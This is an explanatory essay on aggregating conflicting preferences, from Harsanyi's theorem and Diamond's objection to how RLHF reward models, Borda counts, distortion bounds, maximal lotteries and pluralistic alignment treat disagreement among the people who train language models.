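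The better order depends on what people care about. If Ana and Ben paddle the river every week, they may care mainly about how often each gets their way over the year, so it makes sense to average first. A patient who has a treatment only once cares how that one treatment balances pain relief against side effects. A well-balanced average over all patients is little comfort if half of them get no relief and the other half get terrible side effects.

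Averaging costs before combining them tends to favour mixtures. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers rules that combine the average costs of several goals and always count a fall in one cost as an improvement if the others stay the same. It proves that the best policy under any such rule is Pareto optimal and can be a mixture of at most as many fixed policies as there are goals. With two goals, the mixture needs at most two fixed policies and a set of odds, much like the toss between football and ballet.

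Ranking options by the smaller utility causes trouble whether one averages over the coin toss before or after taking the minimum. Someone who averages first prefers the toss, at 0.5, to the middle, at 0.4. But once the coin has landed, the smaller utility is 0, and the same person would rather cancel the result and impose the middle. Someone who averages last never changes their mind in this way, but they choose the middle from the start, even though both sides prefer the toss.

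### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under fairly modest assumptions, only weighted sums avoid both kinds of trouble. He considered a planner, or a society, choosing between lotteries on behalf of a group, and assumed that:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries follow expected utility.
- The planner's preferences do too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner.
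- Everybody, including the planner, uses the same probabilities.

It follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the people's utilities, plus a constant. By the third assumption, the value the planner gives a lottery depends only on the people's expected utilities. When two lotteries are mixed in any proportion, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities from the two lotteries, weighted by that proportion, and the same is true of the planner's. Only a weighted sum plus a constant always preserves these averages.

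These assumptions alone would allow zero or negative weights. The weights can all be positive if the planner must also prefer any change that helps somebody and hurts nobody. The theorem doesn't determine how large each person's weight should be, so Caesar and Bibulus could still disagree about that.

The guarantee at the start depends on everyone sharing the same probabilities. When people disagree about the odds, they can all prefer a lottery that leaves them worse off in total. Suppose Clara is 90 per cent sure it will rain tomorrow, and Dora is 90 per cent sure it won't. They consider a bet in which the loser pays the winner 10 pounds and each pays a 1-pound fee. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 11 = 7 pounds, so both want to bet. But whatever the weather, the two of them together will be 2 pounds poorer. If pounds measure utility and both sisters have the same weight, a planner using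 any single forecast would reject the bet.

### Diamond's objection

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the sum ignores how fairly a planner distributes chances. Suppose a planner can either give an indivisible good to Clara or toss a coin to decide whether Clara or Dora gets it, and the good is worth 1 to each of them. With equal weights, the expected total is 1 either way, so the sum gives the planner no reason to prefer the toss, even though only the toss gives Dora a chance. Diamond thought the toss was clearly better. He accepted expected utility as a standard for individuals but rejected Harsanyi's second assumption, which applies it to society.

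Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who decide for others should meet at least as high a standard of rationality as people who decide for themselves. He also doubted that another lottery would add any fairness, because birth could be seen as a lottery that had already given everyone the same chance of being Clara or Dora. This second argument is hard to accept when the two of them are waiting for the decision. Dora could equally say that she has already had bad luck in the lottery of birth.

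A planner who agrees with Harsanyi can still toss a coin, since the totals are tied and tossing doesn't lower them. The real disagreement begins when the totals differ. If the good is worth 1.01 to Clara and 1 to Dora, a planner who maximises the sum must give it to Clara, while Diamond would presumably still want to give Dora a chance. If Dora would resent being passed over without a draw, her utilities should include that resentment, and the toss may then have the higher total. But counting her resentment doesn't fully answer Diamond's objection, which applies whether or not she minds.

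The tie also means that nobody can select a particular lottery by setting the weights. Qiu and colleagues describe two actions: one scores 0.2 on the first goal and 0.8 on the second, and the other scores the reverse. With equal weights, both actions and every lottery between them total 0.5, so a program that maximises the sum may return any of them. With unequal weights, it returns one of the two actions rather than a lottery. The Tchebycheff rule does let the weights select a lottery. Equal weights give each action a 50 per cent chance, and weights of 3 to 1 give a 75 per cent chance to the action that scores higher on the more heavily weighted goal.

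### Fixed weights in language models

People who train language models also have to balance goals, such as accuracy and brevity. They commonly use a weighted sum of the scores for each goal, with weights fixed throughout training. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat fixed weights as a defect because they can't reach the dents in a trade-off curve. They instead change the weights during training, giving more weight to a goal when the model can still improve a lot on it and when progress on it also helps the others.

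They trained Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and with clear steps. With GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, the results were:

| Weights on accuracy, brevity and clarity | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Clarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| About 1/3 each | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
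| Changing during training | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |

Changing the weights made the answers about a fifth shorter without making them less accurate. This useful gain probably has little to do with dents. In another experiment in the same paper, with different training settings, the fixed weights in the third row produced an accuracy of 0.837, a length of 650 and a clarity of 0.970, so fixed weights could achieve almost the same result. Lu and colleagues also found that the model quickly learned to be brief, after which the changing weights shifted effort to accuracy. That would speed up training whatever the shape of the curve. On two other models, where shortening the answers reduced accuracy, their methods brought only limited gains.

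*CRAFT* (Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in choosing prompts, the written instructions a model receives. Longer prompts tend to be more accurate but cost more to run. On six benchmarks, searches that used a weighted sum found prompts in only a narrow part of the trade-off curve, a result the paper calls *scalarization collapse*. The paper's own method, which keeps a varied set of prompts, had the best average rank, and the weighted sum with equal weights came third.

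Kumar and colleagues cite Das and Dennis, but their own experiment doesn't isolate the problem Das and Dennis described. Each search used one set of weights and kept the prompts with the highest totals, which normally picks out one part of the curve even if the curve has no dents. One would have to combine the results from many sets of weights to find out how much the sum misses.

When a weighted sum can't select a prompt of middling length, users can often do better by mixing a shorter prompt with a longer one. Suppose a 300-token prompt gets 53 per cent of answers right and a 1,000-token prompt gets 63 per cent. Using each for half the questions gets 58 per cent right at an average of 650 tokens. That is both shorter and more accurate than a single 700-token prompt that gets 56 per cent right, so users who can mix lose nothing when the weighted sum leaves that prompt out.

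### When lotteries make the defect harmless

A language model already chooses its answers by lottery, because it gives each possible answer a probability. Qiu and colleagues prove that when a system may choose at random, the average scores it can achieve form a convex set, so every point on the trade-off curve has the highest weighted total for some positive weights. Lu and colleagues point out that the relation between a model's parameters and its scores is far from convex. Both can be true, because this relation may make the best model hard to find even when it has the highest total under the right weights, in which case the remedy is a better search.

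Training usually also penalizes the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. Jiang and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, this penalty gives every set of weights exactly one best solution, and varying the weights then reaches the whole curve. The conditions include a training method that finds the best solution and a system that explores every situation enough.

In the simplest case, a single question with a fixed list of answers, the chance of each answer is proportional to

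(its original chance) × exp(weighted score / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are three answers, each with an original chance of one third. Two are the opposing sides' favourites, and the third is a middle worth 0.4 to each. With β = 0.05, the probabilities are:

| Weight on the first side | First side's favourite | Middle | Second side's favourite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
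| 0.40 | 2% | 2% | 96% |
| 0.49 | 38% | 6% | 56% |
| 0.50 | 47% | 6% | 47% |
| 0.51 | 56% | 6% | 38% |
| 0.60 | 96% | 2% | 2% |

The penalty removes the sudden flip between the two favourites, and equal weights now give them equal chances. But the poor middle still comes up 6 per cent of the time. If β were 1, it would come up 31 per cent of the time, almost as often as in the original model. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the total now includes closeness to the original model as well as the two sides' utilities. Both sides would prefer a plain coin toss.

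In this example, nearly all the change happens between weights of 0.4 and 0.6, so evenly spaced weights produce many near-identical models and few in between. Jiang and colleagues instead estimate how fast the results change with the weights and space the weights accordingly. On the Reddit summaries, they trained a small model for both quality and factual accuracy, with β = 0.05. They measured how unevenly the results were spread by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring results by the average gap. This ratio was 0.65 with evenly spaced weights and 0.30 with their method.

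## What AI systems learn from people who disagree

A weighted sum works only if somebody knows how much each person values each option. Companies that train language models rarely know this about their users. They usually have a large collection of choices people made between two answers to the same question. A model trained on these choices can end up giving a middle answer even when another answer has a higher sum of true utilities.

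### From choices to a trained model

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. It starts with a model that can already write fluent answers and has three steps:

1. The developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer each person prefers. They pool the choices without regard to who made them.
2. They train a second model, the *reward model*, to give every answer a single score that predicts the pooled choices.
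3. They train the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The usual formula in step 2 is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), it predicts that the share of people who prefer a is

1/(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted split is even, and when one scores 1 point higher, about 73 per cent of people are predicted to prefer it.

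Step 1 loses the strength of people's preferences because their choices, like the 101 Club's ballots, don't show how much they care. Pooling also hides which choices came from the same person. The score mostly reflects how many people prefer an answer to the alternatives, but in step 3 the developers use it as a measure of how good the answer is.

### The 101 Club trains a chatbot

Suppose the 101 Club has a chatbot that books one entertainment a week for all its members, and the developers ask every member to compare every pair of options. The 50 football fans and 50 ballet fans value a musical at t = 0.05. The musical lover values both football and ballet at 0, so their comparison of those two counts as half a vote for each.

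| Option | Share who prefer it to its rivals | Average share | Total utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musical | 50.5% against football, 50.5% against ballet | 50.5% | 100 × 0.05 + 1 = 6 |
| Football | 49.5% against the musical, 50% against ballet | 49.8% | 50 |
| Ballet | 49.5% against the musical, 50% against football | 49.8% | 50 |

The musical beats each rival by 51 votes to 50 and gets the highest score, although its total utility is less than an eighth of football's.

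The average share is the option's *Borda count*, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician who proposed a voting rule based on it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people disagree for reasons missing from the reward model's input, its scores rank the answers by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics to much earlier work, but Siththaranjan and colleagues showed what it means for disagreement among the people whose comparisons train language models.

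Borda counts favour answers that many people find acceptable. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins 7 of the individual pairwise comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so red comes first even though most people like blue best.

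Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a defect because it overrides the majority. Whether red is a bad choice depends on how much the blue fans value it. Suppose everyone values their favourite at 1, the three blue fans value red at t, and the two red fans value blue at 0. Red then has a total of 2 + 3t and blue has 3, so red is better whenever t is above 1/3. The Borda count can't take t into account. Red wins because the red fans rank green between red and blue. Without green, blue would win by three votes to two.

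The result can therefore depend on which other answers are in the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and that extra copies can change other answers' scores. People can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. If the three blue fans claimed to like red least, blue would win.

Pooling Ana's and Ben's comparisons would at least keep the canoe away from the rock, because both prefer either side of the river to the middle. An answer that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda count. But a reward model is only guaranteed to preserve that order if it can score each answer separately. Real reward models use the same parameters to score every answer, so fitting many comparisons about one feature can shift the scores of answers that differ in other ways. Halpern and colleagues describe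 a proof that a simplified reward model with shared parameters can give the lower score to an answer that everyone prefers. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

### Two clubs with the same votes

A better formula for the scores wouldn't solve the club's problem. A second club might have 51 members who like musicals best and 50 who like them least. Each group splits evenly between football and ballet, except for one member of the first group who likes the two equally. The musical again beats each rival by 51 votes to 50, and football and ballet tie.

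The pooled votes are the same as the 101 Club's, but here the musical is the right choice. If everyone else values their second choice at 0.05, the musical has a total utility of 51, compared with 27.5 for football or ballet. Any method that uses only the pooled votes must choose the same entertainment for both clubs. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always rank answers by average utility from such data.

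The developers could distinguish the clubs by keeping each member's answers together. Only one member of the first club prefers the musical to both its rivals, compared with 51 in the second. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how common each type of preference is. But if people always choose the option they prefer, their rankings don't reveal t.

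### How hard the training pushes

If the developers train the chatbot only to get the highest score, it books the musical every week, whether the musical leads by a little or a lot.

With a penalty of strength β, the chance of each option is again proportional to its original chance times exp(score/β). The musical's lead in score is only ln(51/50), or about 0.02. If the original model chose each entertainment a third of the time, the results are:

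| β | Musical | Football | Ballet | Average total utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 34% | 33% | 33% | 35.1 |
| 0.05 | 43% | 29% | 29% | 31.2 |
| 0.01 | 78% | 11% | 11% | 15.5 |
| 0.005 | 96% | 2% | 2% | 7.6 |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6 |

The original model had an average total of 35.3, so any amount of training makes the club worse off, and the penalty only limits the damage. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe the result of such training as a middle point between the original model and one that always gives the answer with the highest win rate. The original model isn't necessarily fair. If it had suggested musicals nine times out of ten, a strong penalty would have kept it close to that rate.

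The mixture also depends on how the developers record close votes. According to Halpern and colleagues, when several people judge the same pair, many prominent systems keep only the majority verdict and fit the scores to that. A vote of 51 to 50 then counts the same as a unanimous one, and the musical's lead can become much larger. With a lead of 3, the chatbot would book the musical about 91 per cent of the time even at β = 1.

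### How far the result can fall short

Real people are less consistent than the club's members. They pick nearly at random when they are almost indifferent between two answers, and pick the same one almost every time when they care a lot. The pooled shares therefore contain some information about how strongly people prefer an answer.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much this information is worth. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer, and picks the better of two answers with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s × difference)), where "difference" is the gap between the two utilities and s measures how consistent people are. They define a method's *distortion* as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A method with a distortion of 2 might give users only half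 the average utility that was possible.

If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)).

Gölz and colleagues prove that when RLHF has no limit on how far the model can move, the distortion is at most the square of this number. When s is large, the distortion is at least about s, twice the unavoidable minimum.

| s | Chance of picking the better answer when the utilities are 1 and 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
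| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The minimum comes from populations in which a few people care intensely and everyone else cares slightly. Suppose that s = 5 and that 2.5 per cent of users value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0. The remaining 97.5 per cent value A at 0 and all the others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits almost exactly evenly, so the comparisons barely distinguish A from the other answers. But A's average utility is 0.025, about two and a half times that of the others.

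The 101 Club's members would have to be extremely consistent for the musical to win. It gets the highest score only if s is above about 92, so a fan choosing between options worth 0.05 and 0 must pick the better one 99 per cent of the time. The threshold is this high because the musical wins by a single vote. In a club of 100 with ten musical lovers and 45 fans on each side, 89 per cent would be enough, and the musical's total utility would still be only 14.5, compared with 45 for football.

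Limiting how far the model can move may make matters worse. In another example from Gölz and colleagues, nearly everyone likes answer C best, A slightly and B not at all, while a tiny minority likes only B. Almost all the comparisons involve C. Because the minority reliably picks B, it beats C slightly more often than A does and so gets a higher score than A. If the original model hardly ever gives C and has to stay close to its old behaviour, training can do little except move it from A to B, an answer that is worthless to nearly everyone. In cases like this, the distortion can grow exponentially with s. The same results apply to *direct preference optimisation*, a popular method that doesn't use a separate reward model.

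### What happens with real preferences

These bounds describe worst cases, and measured losses are smaller. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, simulated a population of users based on real people. Standard training disagreed with the population's average preferences 12 per cent of the time.

Aouad and colleagues say the error arises because pooled training discounts people with strong preferences. Suppose an answer is worth 1 to 70 per cent of users and −10 to the rest, and the alternative is worth 0 to everyone. With s = 1, the first group picks the answer 73 per cent of the time and the second almost never does. The answer therefore wins 51 per cent of comparisons, although its average utility is −2.3. Making it worth −1,000 to the second group would hardly change how often it wins.

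The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, fits the scores using only which answer wins each comparison, not by how much. It reduced the disagreement to 8 per cent. In theory, it ranks answers correctly if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. The 101 Club doesn't meet this condition, because a hundred members value the musical slightly below the average and one values it far above, but the sign estimator would still choose the musical.

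Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, generated one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the comparisons to test *Nash learning from human feedback*, which has the lowest possible distortion in Gölz and colleagues' analysis. The method chose one mixture of coffees for everyone. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, so it got about 78 per cent of the utility its own best mixture would have given it. Choosing among the coffees at random gave the worst-served group a distortion of 1.12. Training on everyone's comparisons together raised average utility across the population but made some groups worse off than no training.

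In a second experiment, a language model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while role-playing people of different ages and backgrounds. The distortion for the worst-served group was 1.36 with pooled training and 1.74 with random answers. Training helped even that group, partly because two of the six answers were wrong and hardly anyone preferred them.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers. They calculated that training a model on everyone's pooled comparisons would leave some of these people worse off than choosing between answers at random. Maximising the sum of everyone's estimated utilities would too, because almost any single policy makes some people lose when preferences conflict.

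These results show that some people lose when others get their way, unlike in the musical, where nearly everyone loses. Halpern and colleagues repeat an old criticism of the Borda rule, that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that people love or hate. The criticism is a reason to suspect that chatbots give middling answers no group wants, but it is a theoretical argument about the scoring rule, and the results for the coffee drinkers and annotators don't test it directly.

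Researchers could test this directly by asking people on each side of a disputed question whether they prefer the chatbot's cautious answer or a coin toss between the two sides' favourite answers. The cautious answer might do well. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often the safer choice. Many people would probably rather read a neutral summary of a political dispute than face an even chance of propaganda from the other side, and for them t is above 1/2.

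### Remedies when everyone shares the result

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to a single pooled score. If the club can still book only one entertainment a week, they would give these results:

| Method | What the chatbot books | Average total utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add up groups' scores, based on rankings | Musical | 6 |
| Add up groups' true utilities | Football or ballet | 50 |
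| Help the worst-off group, without lotteries | Musical | 6 |
| Help the worst-off group, with lotteries | Musical 34%, football and ballet 33% each | 34.8 |
| Follow members' favourites in proportion | Football and ballet 49.5% each, musical 1% | 49.6 |
| Maximal lottery | Musical | 6 |

Developers who train a separate reward model for each group can learn which options each group prefers, but not necessarily how strongly. If they use the Borda count, scoring each group's first, second and third choices as 1, 1/2 and 0, the musical gets 51 points and football just over 50.

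Maximising the utility of the worst-off group also requires a measure of how strong people's preferences are, and the result depends on who counts as a group. In the table, the musical lover is a group of one and gets as much protection as 50 football fans. If the developers considered only the two large groups, they would choose a fair coin toss between football and ballet.

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a more flexible version, in which developers maximise total utility but guarantee everyone a minimum. In their data, higher minimums reduced average utility, and a small number of people accounted for the reduction. The club is an extreme case. If nobody may do worse than under an even three-way draw, the chatbot has to use that draw. Protecting the musical lover then reduces the average total from 50 to 35.3.

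Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of scores for each answer, which would reveal disagreement that a single score hides. They tried this on two sets of judgments, one about which answers were more helpful and the other about which were less harmful. They then tested the reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer higher in 25 per cent of cases. A model that estimated ranges, and compared answers using the low end of each range, did so in 13 per cent, with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness. This caution makes sense when a low score may mean serious harm. In the 101 Club, it would favour the musical, because football and ballet are each worth 0 to somebody and the musical is worth at least 0.05 to everyone.

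### Answers in proportion to opinion

Choosing a random member and following their wishes gives the club nearly the best possible total. Ordinary pooled training can have a similar effect if the developers don't fully maximize the model's score. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two answers at a time, with the probabilities that its scores predict. They prove that it has the same average effect on each person's utility as picking a random annotator for each question and following that person's choice. The proof assumes that utility depends additively on a fixed list of features, and that the model faces the same questions in training and in use.

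When people always choose the option they prefer, a rule of this kind also gives them no reason to lie, because each vote only raises the chance of the option it supports. But the rule ignores how strongly people feel. If 99 people slightly prefer one answer and one person would suffer greatly from it, the model still gives that answer 99 per cent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the share of possible utility wasted this way can be arbitrarily close to all of it. The loss was limited in the four sets of real choices they studied, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, car accidents and language models' answers.

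*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* describes training a set of reward models that disagree about each pair of answers in the same proportions as people do. The paper warns that matching people's preferences between pairs doesn't guarantee matching their preferences among three or more answers. For example, a set of reward models that reproduced the 101 Club's votes on every pair could rank the options as the second club's members do. If the chatbot picked one of these models at random and followed it, it would book a musical about half the time, although only one member in 101 likes musicals best.

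### Why a maximal lottery still picks the musical

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose training models towards a *maximal lottery*, and they prove that Nash learning does this. One lottery beats another if, when an answer is drawn from each, a random person is more likely to prefer the first lottery's answer. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats.

If majorities prefer red to blue, blue to green and green to red, all by the same margin, the maximal lottery gives each colour a one-third chance. This avoids an arbitrary choice among the three. But if one option beats every other in a majority vote, as the musical does in the 101 Club, the maximal lottery always picks it.

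This may seem odd, since the club would vote 100 to 1 for a coin toss over the musical. But in that vote, members compare the musical with the toss itself, whereas in the maximal-lottery contest they vote as if the coin has already landed. A football fan votes for football if it came up and for the musical if ballet did. Either way, the musical wins by 51 votes to 50. Nobody has to say what they think of a gamble, so we can't learn t from the contest.

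If people choose less consistently and s is below 92, football and ballet both beat the musical, and the maximal lottery leaves it out. Above 92, the guarantee still holds but is too weak to help, because it allows a distortion of about 46, while the club's is 50/6, or about 8.3.

To rule out the musical, the developers need to ask how strong people's preferences are. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that models trained on this information produced answers that people rated as preferable. For future work, it suggests asking people how much of a fixed budget they would pay for an answer, or inferring the strength of their preferences from their choices between lotteries. The club could use a lottery by asking each member whether they would rather have the musical or an even chance of football or ballet. A hundred members would choose the lottery. People might still misreport their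 preferences to influence the result, as the restaurant couple could.

### When each user can have a different answer

Many chatbots don't need to choose one result for everyone. If each member of the club asks what to do on Saturday evening, the chatbot can recommend football to the football fans, ballet to the ballet fans and a musical to the musical lover. Total utility is then 101, about twice the highest total possible with a shared booking. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that combining people's judgments into one preferred response can be useful when a system has to choose an action, but that a broadly acceptable response doesn't represent the range of people's preferences.

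A chatbot can respect that range without knowing anything about the user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes *Overton pluralism*, in which a model presents all the reasonable perspectives on a subject. For the club, the model would suggest all three entertainments and let each member choose. In *steerable pluralism*, the model adapts its answer to a particular person or group, for example by using a reward model trained on that person's choices.

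Brodkey and colleagues adapt answers to groups that can overlap, such as older people and people with children. Their method keeps a separate lottery over answers for each group, and a user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted mixture of those groups' lotteries. Each time a user compares answers, the method updates the lotteries and weights of that user's groups. With enough data, every group gets at least the same share of the benefit from its own best fixed lottery as Nash learning guarantees for the population as a whole.

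This reduced the worst-served group's average distortion from 1.28 to 1.08 in the coffee experiment and from 1.36 to 1.07 in the experiment about the sky. In both experiments, the worst-served group therefore got about 93 per cent of the utility its own best fixed lottery would have given it. Brodkey and colleagues call the studies exploratory, and they had already seen the coffee data when they chose the groups.

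The benefit depends on how much the groups reveal about people's tastes. If the 101 Club's chatbot knows who has a football season ticket, it can probably tell the fans apart. If it knows only their ages, and age has nothing to do with their tastes, Brodkey and colleagues show that the worst-case guarantee is no better than for a single shared lottery. A chatbot may also guess badly from little information. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that a model can respond to a user's age or background with stereotypes instead of such people's actual preferences.

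Giving people different answers also can't settle a dispute over something they share. A chatbot could give Rosa good reasons to pave less of the garden and Sam good reasons to pave more. Both might rate its advice highly, but they would still have to decide how much of their one garden to pave.
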